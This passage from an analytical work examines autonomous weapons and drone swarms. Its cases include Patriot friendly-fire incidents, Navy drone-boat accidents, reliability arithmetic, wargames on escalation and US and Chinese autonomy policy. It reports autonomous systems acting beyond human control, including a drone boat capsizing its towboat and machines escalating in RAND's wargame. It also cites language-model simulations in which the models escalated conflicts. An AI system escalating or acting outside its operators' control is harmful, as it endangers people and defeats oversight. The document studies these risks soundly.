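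The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from above. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed stopping. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, which suggests that a couple of conspicuous accidents can shift authority to higher command for a long time, even in armed forces that believe in delegation.

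### Training people to trust the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. In the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units on the ground, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

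Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Patriot fired at only 11 targets, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18 percent of its engagements were against its own side. A pilot would care about the first figure, while a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs something closer to the second.

The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. It asked for more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also asked for better information sharing between air-defence systems and for repairs to the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

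Hawley is less confident that more oversight would help. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its answers and stop looking for contrary evidence, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. He blames the Army for encouraging it. The Army became complacent after its success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Training concentrated on what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills", and a crew that passed the drills could go on duty. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. An investigator told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

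The manufacturer had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in cluttered airspace where mistakes are easier to make, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the accidents, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Operators need expert knowledge to recognize the rare cases when the machine is wrong, but they get little practice because the machine normally does the work. Both accidents formally had humans in or on the loop, but Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

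The Army did teach crews to question the system's classifications and add situations like those of 2003 to their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer and that soldiers still left the job before they became really good at it. Similar errors kept occurring in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned. His point about drills applies to any army that hopes a junior commander will supervise a swarm, because someone who has learned only to follow the screen will fail in the same situations as the software.

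### The boat that tried to escape from its tow

The Navy's boats were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that was supposed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. Many of the boats were GARCs, 16-foot craft that BlackSea Technologies builds. Two other companies, L3Harris and Anduril, had written competing software to let the boats operate without a crew.

On 23 June 2025 support boats were towing several GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. One GARC running the L3Harris software suddenly went into autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, so it sped away from the boat towing it. The towline was presumably much shorter than 80 metres, so the GARC could not satisfy the rule. It accelerated, slowed and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its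 captain into the water. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the fullest account of the accident, from Manson's *Project Maven* (2026).

The drone then turned back and headed towards him at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out. The episode lasted three minutes.

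Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent the drone a message that released the safety lock meant to keep it out of autonomous mode. The lock gave no protection because a single remote command could release it. The towboat captain could not take control. Afterwards the programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats clearly display which mode they were in. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

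The Navy was vaguer in public. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine, and that the trial had stopped for a safety review and was adding procedures. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

### A stalled boat and a lost satellite link

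A few weeks later, during another test, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported that one boat was BlackSea's and the other came from its competitor Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

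The Navy has given no official cause for the collision. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. A rule to keep 80 metres away should have prevented the crash if the moving boat had it and could detect the other boat, but public accounts do not establish whether it had such a rule or whether any fail-safe activated. Two of Reuters' sources said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million. Neither the unit nor L3Harris confirmed that the pause was connected to the accidents.

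In August a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen boats floating off the coast for almost an hour. Citing Navy documents, Jeans (2026) reports in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* that the network had struggled in April to carry enough data to control several boats and aircraft at once, and that connections had dropped intermittently in the weeks before the outage. Floating in place is a reasonable response to a lost link during a test, but near an enemy coast it would make the boats stationary targets.

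The programme continued after the setbacks. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that American forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a naval base in Iran, and that a GARC took part in sinking a retired warship off Hawaii on 17 July 2026. A month earlier, Congress's audit office had criticised how the Navy develops such systems, as Ceder reported in *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026).

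### What carries over to a swarm

The keep-away rule is probably the most useful part of the Navy case for swarm designers. It was a safety rule that would have worked in open water, but it became dangerous with a towline attached. Nobody had considered towing in autonomous mode because the software was never supposed to be on in the harbour. Swarm drones have many such rules, including when to keep their distance, when to close up and what to do if a neighbour disappears.

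The Patriot case applies to any swarm that chooses targets from a library. Broader criteria lead the swarm to select more enemy vehicles but also more ambulances, and tighter criteria lead it to select fewer of both. An operator who has to check a target in a minute, or several targets at once, will have the same problem as the Patriot crews, in addition to the workload that OFFSET measured.

Some of the evidence from Patriot doesn't apply to drone swarms. Drones attacking a radar deep inside enemy territory will meet few friendly vehicles, so the ratio of friends to enemies is different. Losing two small drones in a collision is also far less serious than losing a fighter and its pilot. And recognition software has improved enormously since 2003. Hawley grants that the technology is getting better, but he argues that the lessons of older systems about the people who supervise them still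 apply. That seems right for supervised systems, but the argument is weaker when nobody is supervising, because the comparison then depends on how good the software has become.

### Why a swarm is harder to test than its drones

An engineer can test one drone's behaviour fairly thoroughly. But if each drone has five modes (searching, tracking, attacking, returning and waiting), ten drones can be in 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. If the drones are interchangeable and only the number in each mode matters, this falls to 1,001, which a simulator could cover overnight. However, the drones' positions and radio links usually matter too. Ten drones have 45 links between them, and if each link can be up or down, there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns, about 35 trillion.

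Most of these patterns are harmless or nearly identical, but the few that are neither are hard to find. Suppose drones fly in a line, 30 metres apart, at 15 metres a second, and each reports its position once a second. A drone that loses its link to the operator is programmed to stop and hover, and the drone behind will reach it in two seconds. If the same jamming also blocks two position reports, the second drone will receive the hovering drone's position too late to avoid a collision. The hovering rule and the formation rule would each pass a test alone, and they would also pass together if the radio were working.

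Better vision would help, but drones still need radio to locate one another, as Bradley pointed out when he assessed Beihang University's hawk-inspired drones. A jammer can make all of them lose track of their neighbours at once, so they may collide or attack the wrong target. V2U drones might do the same if smoke hides one of them from the others.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published an argument that complex uncrewed vessels are likely to break down at sea with nobody aboard to repair them, and that a vessel that radios for help gives away its position. Designers have to choose between leaving a faulty vessel without help and risking that an enemy finds it. The same applies to drones, although most fly for only minutes or hours and have less time to break down.

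Engineers can reduce the problem by putting a simple program on every drone that overrides its other software if the drone leaves a permitted area. This limits the damage without requiring anyone to predict the whole swarm's behaviour. They can also run thousands of simulated flights, but simulations include only what somebody thought to model. A simulation of the GARC's autonomous mode could have revealed the risk of the harbour accident only if it had included a towline.

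### What a clean test record proves

Armies often present a new swarm after a handful of successful flights. A little arithmetic shows how much such a record is worth. If a swarm fails in a share *p* of its missions, the chance of *n* missions in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Now ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

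p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A swarm that fails in about 26% of its missions (*p* ≈ 0.26) still has about a 5% chance of passing ten independent trials without a fault, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The actual failure rate may be far lower than these limits, but the test hasn't shown that it is.

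Even 300 trials, which would take five months at two a day, prove this much only if they are representative of future missions. Three hundred flights over the same range in good weather mainly show how the swarm performs there in good weather. A flight by a hundred drones also counts as one trial, not a hundred, because the drones share the same software, wind and radio conditions. If engineers later change the software, they strictly speaking have a new system with no test record, and both sides in Ukraine change theirs every few months.

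Tests are almost never large enough to measure rare errors. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft roughly once in 20,000 sorties. To show that a system does so less than once in 20,000 encounters, testers would need about 60,000 encounters without a mistake. No exercise comes close to that number, so armies will discover such faults in war, as the US Army did with Patriot.

Armies don't require people to pass such tests either. No army watches a lieutenant lead 300 attacks before giving him a platoon. It relies on a general understanding of how people behave, including in new situations, and it can ask the lieutenant why he did what he did. Engineers have much less background knowledge of how a particular swarm behaves, so they need the trials more.

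### Ten leaders and ten swarms

Suppose ten lieutenants each lead one attack, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of making a serious error. In another force, ten identical swarms make the attacks. They share one fault, such as a target library that fails in snow, and there is a 5 percent chance that the day's conditions will trigger it. Both forces lose half an attack to error on average, but the lieutenants will rarely lose more than two, while the swarms have a 5 percent chance of losing all ten.

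| Result | Ten leaders with independent errors | Ten swarms with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 60% | 95% |
| One or two failures | 39% | 0% |
| Three or more failures | 1.2% | 5% |
| All ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The better choice depends on how many failures the mission can tolerate. If helicopters can fly only when all ten radars are out of action, the lieutenants fail 40 percent of the time and the swarms 5 percent. If eight radars are enough, the lieutenants fail about 1 percent of the time and the swarms still fail 5 percent. The swarms are therefore better for a single strike that cannot tolerate any failure. An army attacking along a whole front should do better with the lieutenants, because it can usually absorb one or two failures but may not survive ten.

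Real leaders are less independent than this. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software, and officers who attended the same school may make the same mistake at the same time. Real swarms are also less uniform, because snow may fall in one valley and not the next. The table therefore somewhat understates the likelihood of large failures for lieutenants and somewhat overstates it for swarms.

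An army could buy its swarms from two suppliers. Suppose five swarms run one company's software and five run another's, and each program has an independent 5 percent chance of a fault that disables every swarm running it. Compared with running all ten on one program, the chance of losing all ten falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but the chance of losing at least five rises from 5 percent to nearly 10 percent. The gain disappears if both programs depend on the same thing. The Navy had boats from more than one maker and software from more than one company, but boats from both BlackSea and Saronic used Starlink.

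The calculation also treats the fault as random, but in war an opponent may trigger it deliberately. An opponent who discovers that the library fails in snow will attack in snow or create conditions that resemble it. Opponents exploit lieutenants' habits too, but they have to learn each lieutenant's separately, and a lieutenant who has been fooled once may warn the others by radio the same day.

### People make mistakes too

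Swarms should be compared with soldiers as they actually behave. People under fire panic, misread maps, fall asleep, shoot at their own side and sometimes refuse to move. They may also take revenge on prisoners after losing friends, which a drone has no reason to do.

Both of these cases involved human error. Somebody on a dock sent the wrong message, and a tactical director forgot or never knew what mode his batteries were in. The day after the Tornado was lost, a trained American F-16 pilot made nearly the same mistake as the Patriot crew. He fired a missile at a Patriot battery south of Najaf whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, AP reported at the time. According to the Defense Science Board, the battery looked like an enemy one. The missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody.

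People also override limits that designers set correctly. CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, describes an uncrewed boat that capsized in a busy waterway after its operators, who knew about the weather, extended a job beyond the vessel's planned limits. The boat might not have capsized if its control system had been authorised to reject the extension.

Closer human control is not always safer. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking every engagement, and that distrusting the automation can do as much harm as trusting it too much. The nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas caused no damage or deaths, and no crew could have intercepted them manually.

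The case for replacing junior commanders with machines depends mainly on which of them performs better when events depart from the plan. None of the inquiries into these accidents compared trained leaders and software in the same unexpected situations. The tests of Patriot upgrades come closest, but they measure crews and software together, and the crews did badly in unscripted situations.

People may have learned to compensate for unreliable equipment during the Gulf War of 1991. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, part of a Pentagon review, finds that false alarms of missile attack became less frequent after the first eight days. It suggests that people's judgement may have improved or that they may have adjusted their procedures, though changes in the fighting could also explain the decline. The Patriot crews of 2003 had less chance to learn. Some had a minute to decide how to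 respond to their first convincing false alarm, which was caused by an aircraft from their own side.

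## Escalation: what wargames, experiments and real incidents show

The Patriot crews' mistakes in 2003 killed three airmen on their own side but did not enlarge the war. A similar mistake against an opponent during a crisis could start a war. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or area of a conflict. It is inadvertent when it results from deliberate acts whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw.

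Swarms could lead to escalation in three ways. Drones may act and react faster than people can deliberate. An opponent may misread what the drones do, for example by mistaking a defensive move for an attack. And a government that sends machines risks none of its own people, so it faces fewer political consequences and may send them more often.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird argues that a government facing weapons that act at machine speed may strike first, for fear of losing its forces before it can respond. He also argues that a government could misread the purpose of an attack. In his example, NATO swarms attack Russian radars and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive an invading army out of the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces may depend on the same radars and command posts, so Moscow could conclude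 that NATO was preparing to disarm it. Laird also worries that software that exploits every opening might treat an opponent's deliberate pause as a chance to attack.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make the argument about political cost in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They expect autonomous weapons to make small conflicts between strong powers more likely, and they expect some of those conflicts to escalate.

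### A hypothetical exchange: radar, jamming and attack

Suppose two countries, North and South, each patrol their side of a disputed strait with a drone swarm. North's drones jam any radar that has tracked one of them for 10 seconds, and stop jamming 30 seconds after the tracking ends. South's drones treat jamming as the start of an attack and destroy the jammer after 20 seconds of jamming. In both countries, an officer reviews every incident, which takes five minutes, but the drones do not wait for the result.

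- 0:00: A radar on one of South's drones starts tracking a North drone that the wind has pushed towards the boundary.
- 0:10: North's swarm jams the radar. Both sides' computers alert an officer.
- 0:15: The radar loses the North drone, so North's swarm will stop jamming at 0:45.
- 0:30: South's swarm destroys the jamming drones.
- 5:10: The two officers finish their reviews and agree that nobody had intended an attack.

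Each rule is reasonable by itself. North's planners saw jamming as a mild response to being tracked because it hurts nobody, but South's planners knew that real attacks often begin with jamming. Any of the first four changes in this table would have prevented the attack.

| Single change | What happens | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| North's drones move away instead of jamming | The radar loses them and the incident ends | South can push them back just by switching on a radar |
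| South's drones back away from jamming | North stops jamming at 0:45 | South gives up its position to anyone with a jammer |
| South's drones wait 40 seconds instead of 20 | The jamming ends five seconds before they would attack | A real attacker gains 20 seconds |
| South's drones wait for the officer | The officer can call off the attack at 5:10 | A real attacker gains almost five minutes |
| The officers take one minute, but the drones still do not wait | South's drones attack at 0:30 anyway | Nothing, but it does not help |

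Of these solutions, the 40-second wait has the smallest drawback. South's radar might find the drone again once the jamming stopped, and the two swarms could repeat the cycle until the officers stepped in, but neither side would lose any drones. Requiring a North officer to approve every shot would have made no difference, because North never fired.

South's engineers could not know that 40 seconds was long enough unless they knew when North's drones stop jamming, and North has every reason to keep that secret. Engineers can test two conflicting rules together when both are in the same swarm. But nobody has both countries' software, so the two systems can't be fully tested together until the drones meet over the strait.

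Agreements between opponents could help a little. Breaking Defense reports that Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security, convened a wargame about rules for encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft. He argues that the present rules are inadequate because some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't provide, such as round-the-clock lookouts, and others apply only to craft with crews. North and South could agree on how far to stay from the boundary without revealing their software.

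Politicians may also change the rules during a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten their red lines to look tough in negotiations and program them directly into their drone fleets. Crossing one line then triggers an automated response that crosses the next. The scenario is not evidence, but it shows that any safety margin is weak if politicians can shorten it. South's government, for example, might cut a 40-second wait to 20 to show its resolve.

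### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in an invented conflict. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND (2020) used one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* to study how autonomous systems might affect deterrence (discouraging an opponent from attacking). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were allied against a China that had become the strongest country in the region, and all four had autonomous systems. The forces in the game differed in whether people or machines made the decisions and in whether people were physically present.

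Yuna Wong, the lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed. In the game it did, and the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. The team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much, but the fighting grew until people died, and Wong says it was "a different game after that."

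The same could happen in the jamming example. If South's drones destroy only other drones, North loses some equipment. But if the jammer is on a patrol boat with a crew of twelve, drones following the same rule kill people, and North's government has to explain to their families why it is not responding.

To show resolve and commitment, the RAND players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. A government that switches its swarm to automatic is warning its opponent that nobody will reconsider if the opponent crosses the line. The warning works only if the opponent notices the change. Satellites can detect tanks moving to a border, but a drone looks the same in any mode. The government could announce the change, but the announcement could be a bluff. If it keeps the change secret, it warns nobody and may surprise an opponent who is relying on the old behaviour.

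Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, probably because an attacker knows that killing a crew will provoke a response. Yet replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

The game shows that such escalation is possible and how it might unfold, but one game cannot show how likely it is. The players might have escalated just as far with slower weapons. People who have set aside a day for a crisis game rarely choose to wait, and a 2026 article in War on the Rocks points out that wargames, unlike real life, give players a strong bias towards action.

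Randomly assigning players to different versions of a game partly solves this, because the bias affects every version. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that randomly assigned players with at least ten years of experience in national security. The games varied what the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, which made no clear difference to how they judged the risk of escalation. This is only weak evidence against Laird's argument that fast opponents frighten governments into striking first, because knowing that a rival uses AI is much less alarming than seeing its swarm at the border.

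### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The best-controlled evidence is about political consequences, and it is more reassuring. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played American military planners in a dispute between two fictional countries, one of them a US ally. The other shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile, and the teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

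Four of the teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three had lost a small crewed aircraft and the four people aboard. The scenario was otherwise identical.

| What the teams did or discussed | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery of wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
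| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish the other country | 0 | 2 |

Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group about once in 35 times, or 3 percent of the time.

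The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending the other country a bill. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the crewed games, an Army colonel said the gloves were off. Overall, practical reasons mattered more than anger. The teams that had lost people thought only force would prevent more deaths.

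Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so the difference does not depend only on deaths.

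Two real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. A government can more easily pretend nothing has happened when no pilot has been killed or captured.

This restraint has limits. The teams that lost drones still wanted to prevent another attack, and one planned to send fighter escorts and threaten force the next time. Lin-Greenberg expects countries to lose patience after repeated losses, especially if they have few drones. A country flying a swarm could suffer that many losses in a single afternoon. Suppose 48 drones, at a hypothetical $20,000 each, are the only aircraft watching a stretch of coast. Together they cost less than $1 million, too little to fight a war over, but a commander who suddenly cannot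 see the coast may suspect that an invasion is coming.

Governments may also shoot at drones more readily when they expect a mild response, and a further wargame by Lin-Greenberg supports this. The larger number of incidents could cancel out some of the benefit. Suppose that shooting down a crewed aircraft has a 20 percent chance of leading to a wider conflict and shooting down a drone only 2 percent. If opponents shoot down ten drones for every crewed aircraft they would have attacked, and the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a wider conflict is

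1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 18%

These figures are invented, but they show how Lin-Greenberg and Simmons-Edler could both be right, since Lin-Greenberg studies what happens after a loss and Simmons-Edler studies how often governments take the risk. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg writes in his later book that drones add "new rungs on the escalation ladder", with more small steps between peace and war. These steps give governments more places to stop, but may also make it easier to start escalating.

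### Iran and the Global Hawk

The clearest recent case of restraint came after Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. The two countries were already close to conflict after President Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement. The drone cost about $130 million, far more than many crewed aircraft, yet the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than bombing.

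Trump gave the lack of a crew as a reason. Lin-Greenberg quotes him as saying "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident stayed small because the aircraft was a drone.

That is probably right, but the United States still came close to killing people over a drone. Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped a planned strike ten minutes before it was due, after he asked how many people might die and a general told him about 150. He considered this out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

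He also had hours to ask it. An armed escort drone with a standing rule to destroy any missile launcher that fired on the Global Hawk would have responded within seconds and might have killed the launcher's crew. If it had, Iran would have had its own dead to respond to. Losing an aircraft with nobody aboard gives leaders a reason for restraint, but they can act on it only if their drones have not already retaliated.

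### When an autonomous weapon kills by mistake

In Lin-Greenberg's studies, a person shoots down a drone. Worries about swarms are closer to the reverse case, in which an autonomous weapon kills somebody. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included such an accident in a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams.

The teams advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the first round, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organizers randomly varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. By the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. China then tried either to escalate or to preserve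 the status quo.

China's behaviour affected what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically detectable effect. Experienced people apparently made much the same recommendations for an accurate weapon as for an inaccurate one, which casts doubt on the idea that human review will catch unreliable software. Teams that took de-escalatory steps in the first round, before the accident, still had about a 65 percent probability of doing something aggressive in the second, compared with 94 percent for teams that had started aggressively.

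All these players were on the side that owned the weapon. A government whose people had been killed might react differently. A survey could test this by describing the same deaths to every respondent and varying only whether an officer or a program had chosen the target. Respondents might forgive a malfunction more readily than an order, but they might also blame a government for using a weapon it could not control, or not believe its explanation. Lin-Greenberg's survey did not test this, because it varied what the enemy destroyed and not how the enemy decided to fire.

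Neither study tested a swarm. Lin-Greenberg's teams lost one Predator, and Lamparth and colleagues' teams had a single weapon system. An owner can plausibly call one drone's mistaken attack an accident, but if 40 drones attack together because they share a fault, the attack will look planned.

### Why language-model simulations test something else

Several widely reported experiments have put large language models in charge of imaginary countries. In one, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes, models ran eight countries, and all five models tested escalated even when peaceful options were available. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) found the opposite, with a human team escalating while the AI team played defensively.

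Such results reveal little about swarms. A language model in these games reads a briefing and chooses a government's policy, while the drones over the strait compare a radar signal with a threshold. Their exchange needs no language model. The models are also poor substitutes for human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues found that describing every simulated player as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the models' choices. The study used models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also questions whether abstract games between models offer much insight into real escalation. The experiments would become more relevant if armies let language models interpret orders for swarms during a crisis, as the Pentagon's orchestrator might.

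### The officer who might hold fire

Supporters of designing drones' behaviour can argue that it makes crises safer because drones do not panic, seek revenge or disobey. James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear strategy, argues that replacing human empathy, intuition and critical thinking in strategic decisions will be destabilizing. Historical cases support both positions.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Lin-Greenberg notes that Moscow had not authorized the attack. President John F. Kennedy told his advisers that if the Soviets fired on more planes, the United States should bomb the missile sites in Cuba, and those strikes could have killed Soviet soldiers. The generals who gave the order to fire on the U-2 were much more senior than a lieutenant, but they too used their own judgement when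 they could not reach their commander, and they nearly caused a much larger conflict.

The opposite case came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had registered as rocket engines. Petrov stopped a false report from going any further, but nobody knows whether he prevented a war, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

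A program in Petrov's place would have passed on the warning unless someone had written a rule that five missiles were too few to be a real attack. In Cuba, a program might have done better. If Moscow had allowed firing only at attacking aircraft, software that could recognize an unarmed spy plane would have let the U-2 go. But it would have fired automatically if Moscow had programmed it to stop every intruder.

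These cases are famous because so much was at stake, so they cannot show how often officers restrain themselves. The wargames suggest that restraint is hard. After one of Lin-Greenberg's teams lost a crew, an Air Force officer on the team argued for moving forces into position first and using them only if the other country's behaviour didn't change. His teammates overruled him and recommended a strike on a missile site.

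Petrov also had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked when it shot down the Tornado. He could check a second source, and his task was to report an attack, so waiting briefly did not put his own life at risk. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming straight at them. In the exchange over the strait, an officer as careful as Petrov would have finished the review almost five minutes after the attack. An army that wants officers to exercise restraint has to give them time and some independent information, and make the drones wait for their decision.

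Programming drones' behaviour in advance removes panic at the front, but frightened leaders in the capital can still shorten a delay or widen a target list, and their decision then reaches every drone at once. RAND's players changed the settings during the game to show resolve. Drones also do not disobey, which helps when the order is wise. But a lieutenant might refuse to fire on a fishing boat, or at least ask again, while a drone will fire if its rules allow it.

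The strongest reason to think swarms could be safer is that a drone has no life to protect. A crew that believes it is under attack will usually defend itself, and no sensible army would order it not to. But planners can order drones to accept losses and never shoot first, as long as the drones are not protecting people. South could have given its drones this order, and would then have lost its view of the strait for 35 seconds. It would also need another way to tell harmless jamming from the start of an invasion, because an opponent who learned the rule could jam the drones before a real attack.

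## Who decides and who answers: rules on human judgment

If South's drones had killed a patrol boat's crew in the hypothetical clash over the strait, South would have had to explain who decided to kill them. The reviewing officer had not made that decision, and the planner who set the 20-second rule may have made it months earlier without thinking about patrol boats.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to such attacks. The people who plan or carry them out must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A platoon leader usually makes these judgements shortly before an attack, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon makes them earlier and may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).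 Governments disagree about how far in advance these judgements can acceptably be made.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually, so one order may lawfully start many attacks.

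The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or ask an operator for further instructions.

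Some weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend occupied bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

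The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for swarms. An officer who selects an air-defence battery as a target group has arguably chosen the target. But the 48 drones in the earlier example searched a wide area for matching vehicles and might have found a different battery that nobody had selected. The larger the search area, the weaker the claim that the officer chose the target. The Pentagon's lawyers would have to decide when the drones stop qualifying for the exemption.

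The directive is also a policy, not a statute. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

### China's five conditions

China said at the UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2022 paper, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types and listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable type. The table applies these characteristics to the emergent-coordination version of the 48-drone swarm, assuming its designers left out the radio receiver.

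| China's characteristic | Does the swarm have it? |
|---|---|
| Enough payload to kill | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes, after launch |
| No way to stop it once it has started | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it looks for particular vehicles |
| Learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | No |

China's definition would not cover this swarm even if it attacked beside a hospital and nobody could recall it. The definition would probably not cover the Russian V2U without a modem either. Armies have little reason to build a weapon that kills regardless of its target, and existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a ban based on this definition would require China to give up almost nothing. Hepworth and colleagues consider the 2018 criteria technologically and logically implausible.

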